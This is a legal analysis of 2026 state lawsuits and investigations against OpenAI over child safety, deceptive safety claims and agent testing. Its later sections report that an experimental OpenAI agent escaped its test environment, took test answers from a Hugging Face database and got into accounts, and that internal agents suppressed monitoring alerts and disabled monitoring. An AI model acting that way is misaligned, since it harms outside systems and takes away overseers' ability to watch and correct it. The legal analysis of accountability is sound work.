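But the motion goes further than California's law, which regulated pork sold in the state and left farmers free to raise pigs differently for other markets. Florida wants to stop the work itself, including work on models that OpenAI might never offer in the state. The Court in *Ross* distinguished an earlier case about a state law that directly regulated transactions with no connection to the state, and OpenAI would argue that the motion belongs in that category. OpenAI could also cite *BMW v. Gore* (1996), which held that a state may not punish a company in order to change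 conduct that is lawful in other states. That case concerned punitive damages, but its principle fits an injunction fairly well here, since no general law in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, forbids training a model without outside guardrails.

An injunction also has to fit the harm, and courts try to make it no more burdensome than the plaintiff's protection requires. Florida's complaint is about children's data, misleading advertisements and conversations that encouraged violence or suicide. A halt to new models would leave the current ChatGPT on sale with the same features, and might delay a safer replacement. The agent incidents are a better reason to restrict development, but their known targets were companies and government bodies outside Florida, not Florida consumers.

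The remedies section of Florida's UDAP law lets a court impose reasonable restrictions on a defendant's future activities to keep it from engaging in the same type of business, and even order an enterprise to dissolve or reorganise. Florida's best argument is probably that the power to close a business includes the lesser power to make it accept independent checks. A judge would still have to find the restriction reasonable in light of the violations the state has proved.

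The requests on children's data and false safety claims therefore have a much better chance than the request on development. If the judge wanted to act on future models, a narrower order could bar OpenAI from offering any new model to Floridians until an independent body had tested it. That order would closely resemble California's pork law, and OpenAI would have to either submit the model for testing or withhold it from the state.

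## Lawsuits by nine other states, and what earlier settlements required

On 14 October 2026, about two weeks after Florida asked for its injunction, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own state courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, announced a ninth suit, for $2.035 billion, on 17 November (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). California sued at about the same time, according to *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026).

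Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, and the eighth, Arizona's, is a Democrat. Oregon's and California's attorneys general are also Democrats. In Canada, British Columbia sued OpenAI in September over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

### What the states allege

The eight October complaints come from the same outside lawyers and share long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. The states say OpenAI created this impression partly outside its advertising, through its nonprofit status (which it has largely abandoned), an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the app's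 age ratings of 12+ and 13+.

Arizona's complaint has five counts, all under its consumer fraud statute. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, treats them as a guide to the suits that rely entirely on consumer protection law:

- deception through false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app store ratings
- deception by omission, because OpenAI hid its use of flattery and a human-like manner to make users dependent
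- unfairness in designing a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks
- unfairness in offering unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice
- deception about testing, because OpenAI failed to secure the environments in which it tested its agents and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers.

OpenAI will probably argue, as Meta did, that people who harmed themselves after using its product were already in crisis. That is a serious defence to a negligence claim, because the state must prove that the chatbot caused the harm. It matters much less to a deception claim, which depends on whether OpenAI's safety statements were likely to mislead a reasonable parent. OpenAI also points to the protections it has added, including parental controls, break reminders and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it introduced in August. These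 protections help it defend recent statements more than older ones.

Other states brought claims that Arizona did not. Arkansas added common-law claims for negligence, public nuisance and defective design, much as Florida did. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) reports that Nebraska sued under its Consumer Protection Act, its Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a newer law on the design of online services for children. Iowa brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

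Oregon's public case is mainly about children. Attorney General Rayfield accuses OpenAI of knowing that ChatGPT harms them and misleading the public about it. Oregon's UDAP law gives him less room than the other states' laws do to argue that a practice is simply unfair. It prohibits a long list of specific practices, and he can use its general ban on unfair or deceptive conduct only after adopting a rule that identifies the conduct. This makes false statements about a new technology much easier to challenge than its design.

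### Penalties and proof of intent

Similar claims can carry very different penalties in the nine states. This table gives the maximum civil penalty under each state's main UDAP statute and what the state must show about the company's state of mind.

| State | Maximum per violation | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | $10,000 | Knew or should have known, for penalties |
| Arkansas | $10,000 | Knowledge, under some provisions only |
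| Idaho | $5,000 | Knew or should have known |
| Iowa | $40,000 | Intent that others rely on it, for omissions only |
| Kansas | $10,000 | Knew or had reason to know, for false claims; wilfulness, for omissions |
| Montana | $10,000 | Knew or should have known, for penalties |
| Nebraska | $2,000 | None stated |
| Oregon | $25,000 | Knew or should have known, for penalties |
| West Virginia | $5,000 | Repeated and wilful violations, for penalties |

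In most of these states, the attorney general does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended to deceive. The complaints rely heavily on whistleblowers and internal critics, whose warnings help show that the company should have known. Claims about omissions are harder to prove in Kansas and Iowa, where the state would have to show something close to a deliberate decision to keep quiet, so OpenAI's internal records are important.

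Iowa has the highest maximum penalty per violation in the table but may not collect the most. Its statute does not count a course of conduct as several violations merely because the company repeats it to more than one person. If OpenAI made one misleading statement to 100,000 people, Iowa could probably seek $40,000, while Idaho, with a maximum of $5,000, could argue for $500 million by counting each person as a violation. Iowa could seek more if it found many different false statements.

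Some states can add to these amounts when the victims are vulnerable. Arkansas is seeking another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person, according to Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. Iowa also seeks higher penalties for harm to older residents, and argues that OpenAI tried to attract them with events on AI skills. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that the highest penalty sought in October was $50,000 per violation. Nebraska's children's design law is probably the basis for that figure, since none of the main UDAP statutes allows so much.

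Oregon is demanding $2.035 billion, which is exactly 81,400 violations at $25,000 each. That suggests the state started from a count of some kind. But OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) describes the money as damages to compensate Oregonians, so penalties may be only part of the total.

### Privacy claims

Florida used the federal children's privacy law, COPPA, as a standard for its own UDAP claim. Arkansas and Montana can directly enforce their own privacy statutes, both of which protect teenagers, whom COPPA does not cover.

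Amendments to Montana's Consumer Data Privacy Act took effect in October 2025. Companies now need consent to process the data of anyone under 18 for targeted advertising, sale or profiling, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Montana Consumer Data Privacy Act* (2026). They also need consent to use a design feature to significantly increase or extend a minor's use of a service. For a younger child, a parent must consent. Montana alleges that OpenAI collected minors' data and users' precise locations without consent, and used manipulative design to undermine their choices. The maximum penalty is $7,500 per violation, according to Safar's *Montana Consumer Data Privacy Act*.

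The rule on design features may be more important. Under an ordinary UDAP law, a state that objects to a flattering chatbot has to persuade a judge that flattery is unfair or that hiding it is deceptive. Montana's legislature has already required consent for features that keep minors using a product. The state still has to prove that ChatGPT's manner has that effect, and that OpenAI knew or wilfully ignored that it was dealing with minors. Montana also cannot apply the 2025 rules to anything OpenAI did before they took effect.

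Arkansas sued under its Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act, alleging that OpenAI collects children's data without proper age checks, uses it for purposes such as targeted advertising and keeps it too long. As in Florida, OpenAI can argue that COPPA preempts stricter state duties, but only for children under 13.

Kentucky's attorney general set a precedent for these claims in January 2026 by suing a chatbot company eight days after the state's privacy law took effect, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot*.

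### Why the states sued separately

The attorneys general could have filed one case together, as 33 states did against Meta in federal court in California in 2023. Several other states sued Meta in their own courts. The joint complaint included COPPA claims, which gave the federal court jurisdiction and allowed it to also hear the state-law claims.

Iowa's Brenna Bird told reporters that she was doing it differently this time because Iowa's consumer protection law lets her act for all the Iowans whom OpenAI has hurt, and a claim under state law belongs in state court. Nebraska's Mike Hilgers wanted parents on a Nebraska jury to decide what the harm to the state was (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

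Juries probably also explain where some of the states filed. Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas and Montana filed in the counties that contain their capitals. Arkansas, Nebraska and West Virginia chose smaller counties elsewhere, as Florida had.

New Mexico sued Meta in its own state court, without other states, and a jury awarded $375 million in civil penalties because Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they were not. New Mexico's maximum penalty is $5,000 per violation, so the award implies at least 75,000 violations. In August 2026 a judge ordered another $567 million in relief.

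Separate suits also put more pressure on the defendant. When related cases are in federal court, a judicial panel can send them all to one judge for pretrial work, which saves the defendant money and produces one set of early rulings. No panel can do this for cases in different states' courts, so OpenAI has to argue the same points before ten judges or more, counting Florida and California. A win in Idaho does not bind a judge in Kansas. If one judge orders OpenAI to hand over a damaging document, the others will probably hear about it.

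OpenAI may again try to move the cases to federal court, but it would face the same difficulty it had in Florida, where a judge sent the case back to state court in September. It also could not rely on the federal law that lets defendants move some "mass actions", in which many people's claims go to trial together, to federal court. The Supreme Court held in *Mississippi ex rel. Hood v. AU Optronics* (2014) that a state suing on its residents' behalf is a single plaintiff, even when it seeks money for them.

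Separate lawsuits have disadvantages for the states too. Each state must prove harm to its own residents, and courts could issue conflicting orders on ChatGPT's design. If OpenAI won an early, well-reasoned ruling on free speech, other judges could follow it. The states limit the expense by sharing lawyers.

### Lawyers paid by results

Iowa's proposed contract with outside lawyers shows how a state with a small legal staff can take on a company of OpenAI's size. On 29 April 2026, more than five months before suing, the attorney general's office asked the state's Executive Council for permission to hire the law firm Kibler Fowler & Cave for a contingent fee. The firm would be paid only if the state recovers money, and its fee would be a share of that money.

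In the letter *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026), the Iowa Attorney General argued that the claims were novel and that no court had yet entered judgment on such claims. The office expected long disputes over evidence, many depositions, expert witnesses and even "complex antitrust questions". It determined that hiring special counsel was cost-effective and in the public interest, and that a competitive procurement process was "not feasible under these unique circumstances". The letter left the fee amount to a separate agreement.

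Business groups, including the Institute for Legal Reform, have long objected to such contracts. A public lawyer is supposed to weigh the public interest, which sometimes means dropping a case or accepting a promise to change instead of money, but a lawyer working for a percentage loses income by doing either. The fees can also be very large. After Texas settled with the tobacco companies in 1998, arbitrators awarded its private lawyers $3.3 billion. Critics add that these contracts let an attorney general run expensive litigation without asking the legislature to fund it, and that the work can go to political donors.

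The objection is especially strong in the OpenAI cases because the states want safety measures as well as money. A settlement with a small payment and strict outside testing might serve Iowans well but earn the firm very little.

The states reply that they could not bring many of these cases without contingent fees, because few offices can afford years of litigation against a company that can outspend them. Taxpayers also risk little if the case fails. Courts have generally accepted these contracts, despite concerns about divided loyalty, if public officials stay in charge. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), California's supreme court allowed local governments to use contingent-fee lawyers against lead paint makers as long as government lawyers controlled the important decisions, including whether to settle. Some legislatures also limit the fee, including Florida's, which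 caps it at $50 million.

Control by public officials addresses the legal objection better than the practical one, because an office that hires a firm for lack of staff will depend on that firm's advice about when to settle. A fee cap like Florida's helps, because once the recovery is large enough to reach the cap, the lawyers gain nothing by seeking more money instead of better terms.

### What earlier settlements required

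Most attorney general suits end in settlements. If these do too, the settlement terms will determine what the companies must do. Three earlier settlements, with a hospital software company, a student lender and Meta, give some idea of what states can obtain.

Texas settled with Pieces Technologies in September 2024. Pieces, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' conditions for staff. It had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the attorney general concluded that this was probably inaccurate. The state used its ordinary UDAP law. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but for five years it accepted the following terms:

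- If it advertises a measure of accuracy, it must explain what the measure means and how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings.
- It may not mislead customers about the product's accuracy, testing or monitoring.
- It must tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses, along with the product's limitations, its intended purpose and the type of data used to train it.

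Massachusetts settled with Earnest, a student loan company, in July 2025. Earnest used AI models to decide who received loans and at what price. One input was the default rate among past students of the applicant's college, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A separate rule automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card. The attorney general treated Earnest's failure to guard against unequal outcomes as a violation of the state's UDAP law, and also relied on federal fair lending law.

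Earnest paid $2.5 million and agreed to reorganise how it manages its models. According to *State AGs, and Mark Twain, Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use* (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2025), it must test its models, create an oversight team, give people a way to report concerns about bias and keep a yearly inventory. It must also write policies for the models it develops in future, and stop using the college default rate and the citizenship rule.

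Meta's settlement of August 2026 is far larger than any earlier state settlement over AI, whichever reported figure is used. States had accused the company of designing its platforms to be addictive to children, and Meta agreed to settle for $18 billion, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* describes $18 billion as the most that Meta could pay, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) gives a total of $16.7 billion.

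The states' case against Meta was also about product design, including endless feeds, notifications and weak age checks. The October complaints make similar accusations about ChatGPT's flattery, its imitation of human feeling and its lack of age verification. Meta's settlement shows OpenAI what a company with strong lawyers and similar defences was willing to pay to avoid further trials. It does not prove that these design choices are illegal, because a settlement sets no precedent.

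### Which terms could apply to a frontier developer

The Pieces terms would be the easiest to apply to frontier developers, which publish test scores and make claims about how rarely their models err or misbehave. A state could require OpenAI to explain how it calculated each figure or have an auditor check it. The duty to disclose known harmful uses would also fit, and developers already publish some of this information voluntarily. But a company that makes no claim about a risk would have nothing to explain or audit, and the disclosure duty would not cover a model that a developer keeps in-house, because Pieces only had to inform its customers.

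Earnest's settlement terms go further, since they govern how the company builds and tests models before customers see them. A frontier developer could likewise agree to a written testing programme, an oversight team, an internal channel for safety complaints and an inventory of its models, including unreleased ones. It would be harder to decide what to test for. Earnest tests its models against fair lending law, which roughly defines an unlawful result. UDAP law has no comparable definition of a dangerous model, so the settlement would have to supply one.

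The states could also realistically ask for design changes for minors, such as age checks and limits on features that prolong conversations. These changes follow directly from the states' claims, and OpenAI says it has already built some of them.

Several of the October demands go well beyond the earlier settlements. Stan reports that Arkansas has asked the court to suspend tests of OpenAI's most advanced models until independent monitors have verified the company's safeguards. The state also wants to prohibit self-improving models unless OpenAI first demonstrates that they will follow human values. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states demand restrictions on self-improving models. Neither the Pieces nor the Earnest settlement prevented a company from developing a model or let an outsider veto testing.

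The closest precedents are two federal settlements. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed with the FTC to delete models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. That settlement supports the states' requests for data deletion, and would support a request to delete models trained on children's data. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance in its stores. That settlement is a precedent for suspending a technology, but it concerned a company's use of a tool on its own customers and did not restrict the tool's developers.

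The October states are somewhat better placed than Florida to ask for limits on development. Florida's complaint did not mention rogue agents, but the new complaints cite them from the start, and Arizona's and Iowa's each include a count about testing. California has a further advantage because OpenAI is headquartered there, which would make it much harder to object that the state is regulating work done elsewhere.

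A settlement could also include terms that a judge could not order after a trial, as the Supreme Court held in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986) for settlements that a court approves as decrees. OpenAI could therefore agree to outside approval before it tests certain models, even if no UDAP law authorises a judge to require it. The company would have reason to resist, because the agreement would not bind Anthropic, Google or xAI. Its spokesperson has said that it wants policies covering the whole industry, which a state can offer only by reaching similar agreements with OpenAI's competitors or by passing a law.

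## Investigations of the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent left its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Several of the October complaints and California's November suit draw on this incident.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July. It had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had deliberately reduced some of their safeguards for the test. The models took the test's answers from a Hugging Face database and also got into four accounts on other services. The agent ran on a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI said was "never intended for public release". The company later shut down the prototype and brought in outside advisers to review the incident.

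The known damage was fairly small. According to Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach*, Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. The main victim was a company rather than a consumer, which complicates most of the legal theories available to the states.

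### From a letter to a lawsuit

States were already investigating OpenAI when its agent broke into Hugging Face. On 12 June, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, had sent the company a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of state attorneys general. Bernama's *OpenAI Being Investigated By Coalition Of 42 US State Attorneys General* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for the coalition's size. New York and Colorado are among the states leading the investigation, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*.

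The coalition wanted documents on advertising, user engagement, consumer and health data, minors and older people, deep learning models, and internal policies, according to a source cited in Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) also lists sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Most of these topics concern people who use ChatGPT. A different group of states made the first formal response to the July incident.

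On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026), Brenna Bird, and 14 other attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman. All 15 are Republicans, as The Next Web noted in *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. They asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, including records of the intrusion, the prototype, staff concerns about testing and any earlier intrusions by its models. They also asked it to protect whistleblowers and to stop evaluations of this kind until it could show that it was able to run them "in a controlled and responsible way".

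A preservation letter puts a company on notice that it may be sued, but does not oblige it to hand anything over. A company that expects a lawsuit must keep the relevant evidence, and a court can punish it for destroying that evidence, for example by letting the jury assume that the missing documents were damaging. After 3 August, OpenAI could hardly claim that it did not expect to be sued. The request to stop testing has no comparable force, because only a judge can order a company to stop. The attorneys general cited no specific statute, only possible breaches of state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes.

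The Alabama Attorney General went further on 20 August, issuing *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), which is equivalent to a civil investigative demand. Its 16 requests cover all documents on the intrusion and the testing that led to it, every other case in which an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a computer or account, and the losses anyone suffered. One request is for the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. OpenAI had until 14 September to respond, with a sworn statement that it had withheld only privileged material.

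OpenAI is legally required to answer a valid subpoena. If it doesn't, an attorney general usually has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and OpenAI risks contempt only if it then disobeys the court. By mid-September Alabama had not received everything it wanted (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*). Katherine Robertson, the chief counsel who signed the subpoena, said that before deciding on further action, the state wanted to learn what had happened and how OpenAI planned to fix it.

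Six of the 15 states that signed the letter sued OpenAI in October. Florida, another signatory, cited the incident in its September motion for an injunction. Iowa included a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents, as Bernard and Hendrix reported. Once a state sues, a judge can order OpenAI to produce documents and its employees to testify under oath. If the state proves its case, the judge can also order the company to change how it works. But to sue, a state has to describe conduct that the law forbids, whereas it can investigate with little more than a reason to suspect a violation.

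California had opened its own investigation by early September, and on 16 November it filed a suit that is entirely about experimental models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that the company's experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*) and accuses it of stonewalling state investigators (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

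OpenAI replied that California appeared to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The objection has some merit, since Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their systems took unsanctioned actions during cybersecurity tests, according to KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026). But the objection is more a complaint about fairness than a legal defence, because a state can generally choose which company to sue first. If California wins, the other developers will have to reconsider how they run their own tests.

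### Limits on what a state can demand

In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency does not need evidence of a violation to demand information. It may investigate just to make sure that the law is being followed, as long as the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. Many state courts apply a similar test to their own officials.

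OpenAI's best objection to Alabama's subpoena is probably relevance. None of the 16 requests mentions Alabama consumers, and many have no date limit, as The Next Web pointed out in *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. OpenAI could argue that an attack on another technology company has little to do with deceptive trade in Alabama. The state can answer that OpenAI told the public, including Alabamians, that it tested its models safely, and that nobody can check this claim without the testing records. That answer justifies the requests about the July test better than it justifies the request to identify everyone who ever complained about any test.

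Complying could also be burdensome. The 15 attorneys general quoted a news report that OpenAI's evaluations produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with it. A request for "all documents" about such tests could cover an enormous quantity of machine-generated logs. Companies and states usually negotiate which employees' files to search, for which dates and in what order. OpenAI's incomplete response in September may therefore have been part of such a negotiation rather than a refusal.

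A company can rarely refuse a demand entirely by claiming trade secrets. Alabama's rules of evidence let it withhold them only if doing so does not conceal fraud or cause injustice, and the two sides usually compromise by agreeing that the state will keep them confidential. The federal suit described in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) instead challenged a law that makes developers disclose their training data to the public, which would destroy the secret. An investigator who reads the same material in confidence does much less harm. OpenAI has a stronger reason to resist handing over records that would help someone else carry out a cyberattack, because a state office may protect them less well than OpenAI does. A judge could reduce that risk by letting the state's experts inspect the records at the company.

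A company that objects can ask a state court to narrow or cancel the demand, or it can refuse and wait for the state to go to court. Federal courts used to be reluctant to get involved. In *Google v. Hood* (2016), a federal appeals court would not block a 79-page subpoena from Mississippi's attorney general, because he had not yet tried to enforce it and Google could still object in state court if he did.

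In *First Choice* (April 2026), the Supreme Court unanimously let a religious nonprofit challenge a New Jersey subpoena in federal court. The state had demanded up to ten years of information, including donors' names, home addresses and employers, according to Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *Supreme Court Saved the First Amendment From a Preclusion Trap* (2026). Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026) reports the Court's reasoning that a demand for donors' names can deter people from supporting a group even if only officials will see the list.

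OpenAI could most plausibly use this ruling to resist the request for names of employees who raised concerns. It could argue that employees will stop reporting problems if the government may learn their names. But employees who report a problem at work are not much like the donors of an advocacy group, and Alabama had joined the other states in asking OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers. OpenAI would also have to choose its court carefully, because if it took its constitutional objections to a state court first and lost, a federal court might have to treat the matter as settled.

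### Whether consumer law covers a model that nobody could buy

A state can investigate on suspicion, but to win a lawsuit it has to show that the law covers what OpenAI did. The prototype had no price, customers or advertising, and the break-in was not a transaction. Whether these facts defeat a claim under a UDAP law depends largely on the statute's wording.

Iowa's consumer fraud statute covers only conduct connected with the sale, lease or advertisement of merchandise, which includes services. To use it against the testing of agents, Iowa would have to show that the testing was part of selling or advertising a product such as ChatGPT. Alabama's statute defines trade or commerce more broadly, including any that affects the people of the state, but its general ban covers deceptive and unconscionable practices and does not mention unfair ones. California's unfair competition law is the broadest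 of the three. It forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and testing models is plainly part of OpenAI's business.

The facts help the states somewhat. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the prototype, and the attorneys general treated GPT-5.6 Sol as a released model. Developers also test models partly to decide which products to sell and with what safeguards. OpenAI can reply that the test used a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards, not the version its customers used.

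Courts have sometimes refused to apply consumer statutes to a company's internal affairs. In *White v. Thompson* (2010), North Carolina's supreme court held that the state's UDAP law did not cover a dispute among partners in a single business, because the legislature had meant to regulate dealings between businesses or between businesses and consumers. OpenAI could use that reasoning to defend an experiment that stayed on its own computers, but the argument would be much weaker here because the agent interfered with another business.

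Injury is a separate problem for a state that relies on unfairness, because the federal test, which many states follow, requires substantial injury to consumers. Those consumers do not have to be the company's own customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a website let people create cheques without verifying that they controlled the bank account, and fraudsters used it to take money from strangers. A federal appeals court held the company liable for an unfair practice even though many of the victims had never dealt with the company.

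But the account holders in *Neovi* lost money, while the known losses at Hugging Face were some internal data and credentials. A state would have to argue that Hugging Face counts as a consumer, or that the public faced a significant risk of worse harm. California does not always apply the federal test, so Bonta may have an easier time than attorneys general elsewhere.

The test also requires the state to weigh the injury against the benefits of the practice. OpenAI can say that a developer must measure how well a model can hack before deciding which safeguards it needs, and that these measurements help people who defend computer networks. The states can respond that a properly isolated test would have produced the same information without the break-in. That seems right, so poor containment is a much better target than the testing itself. The benefits of testing also weaken the August request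 that OpenAI suspend these evaluations, since a developer that stopped them would know less about how dangerous its models were.

### Promises about safe testing

A deception claim avoids most of these difficulties because it depends on what OpenAI told the public about the model, which does not have to be for sale. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured people it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. Arizona's October complaint makes a similar claim.

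*Kasky v. Nike* (2002) is a useful precedent in California. An activist accused Nike of making false statements, in press releases and letters, about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. Nike had described the shoes themselves accurately, but the state's supreme court held that its statements about the factories could be commercial speech, subject to the laws against false advertising and unfair competition. By the same reasoning, a developer's false statement about how it tests its models could be deceptive even if the models work well.

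The state still has to show that the statement was material to customers. OpenAI will probably say that nobody subscribes to ChatGPT because of how the company isolates its experiments. That may be true of most individuals, but a business that gives OpenAI's agents access to its computers has good reason to care whether OpenAI can control them. The company will also say that it described its aims honestly and that a security failure does not make an honest statement false. To answer that, the state would need internal records showing what OpenAI knew when it made the statement.

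OpenAI's public statements after the incident could also matter. In July, the company said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The 15 attorneys general wrote that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. The accounts could both be accurate if OpenAI noticed odd behaviour on its own systems without realising where it had led. Alabama asked for all materials on how OpenAI discovered the intrusion, which should settle the question.

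### Computer crime, data breach and nuisance law

Computer crime statutes generally punish a person who *knowingly* gets into a computer without permission. OpenAI's staff set the models a hacking test, but nothing public suggests that they wanted the models to attack Hugging Face. A prosecutor would have to argue that earlier escapes had put the company on notice, and carelessness about a risk is usually not enough for this crime. Some of these statutes also let the computer's owner sue, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

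Data breach laws fit even less well. They mainly require an organisation that holds personal information to notify the people it belongs to when someone else gains access to it. Here that duty would fall on Hugging Face, and only if the datasets contained the kinds of information the law protects, such as social security numbers. The headline of the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) called the incident a "Massive Artificial Intelligence Data Breach", but the subpoena cites only the state's deceptive trade practices law.

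Public nuisance is more promising because it requires neither a sale nor a consumer. In California, a nuisance includes anything that is harmful to health or obstructs the free use of property, and it is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. A court could order abatement, which could mean requiring OpenAI to fix how it contains and monitors its experiments. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, knowing it was dangerous. Bonta likewise stresses that OpenAI knew what its models could do.

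The public nuisance argument is weakest on how many people the conduct affected. The agent broke into one company and a few accounts, whereas lead paint was in a very large number of houses. California Attorney General Bonta answers that OpenAI's testing puts critical infrastructure and the public at risk. His office argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that people should not have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". A judge could accept that a continuing danger to many networks is a public nuisance. But the state would have to prove that the danger continues, and OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since July.

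### Incidents that stay inside the laboratory

According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this but never reached anyone else's computers, safety researchers would take it seriously, since monitoring is one of the main ways to notice misbehavior, but a state would have very little to sue over. An unfairness claim would probably fail because no outsider was injured, and computer crime laws protect other people's computers more than they restrict what a company does on its own computers.

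Nuisance law lets a court act before harm occurs, but judges usually want convincing proof that the harm is likely. The state might have a deception claim if the company had promised that its monitoring could not fail. The risk of such claims gives developers an unfortunate reason to say less about their safety practices.

Investigative powers are more useful here than lawsuits because an attorney general can ask for records before anyone can show a violation. But the office first has to know there is something to ask about. Alabama based much of its subpoena on OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's technical report and a Reuters story based on inside sources. If the agent had stayed inside OpenAI's network, Hugging Face would have had nothing to report, and the state would have depended on OpenAI or a whistleblower to reveal the problem. Newer statutes such as California's SB 53 try to address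 this by requiring developers to report certain incidents.

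## Character.AI and Grok: the free speech and Section 230 defences

When a state sues a company over what its chatbot wrote or drew, the company can invoke Section 230, which covers content supplied by others, and the First Amendment. These federal defences matter much less in a case about a break-in.

Two sets of cases show how far the free speech and Section 230 defences might go. Kentucky sued Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. Several states have also pursued xAI over sexual images that users made with its chatbot, Grok. Only xAI is a frontier developer, but an earlier private suit against Character Technologies led to an important ruling on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech.

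### The warning letters of 2025

The attorneys general began with letters. In August 2025, shortly after internal Meta documents showed that the company let its AI assistant flirt with children, 44 of them wrote to a dozen companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They demanded policies that stop chatbots from sexualising children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025).

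In December, Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Massachusetts and West Virginia led a second letter (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025)). In it, 42 attorneys general wrote to Character Technologies and other AI companies. They wanted safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", meaning replies that flatter users or feed false beliefs, and warned of civil and criminal liability (Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026)).

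These warning letters are not legally binding and, unlike a civil investigative demand, do not require an answer. But a state can later use them to help prove what a company knew. xAI received the August letter about four months before it gave all users Grok's image tools. Virginia signed that letter and is now seeking penalties from xAI that apply only if the violations were wilful.

### Kentucky's case against Character Technologies

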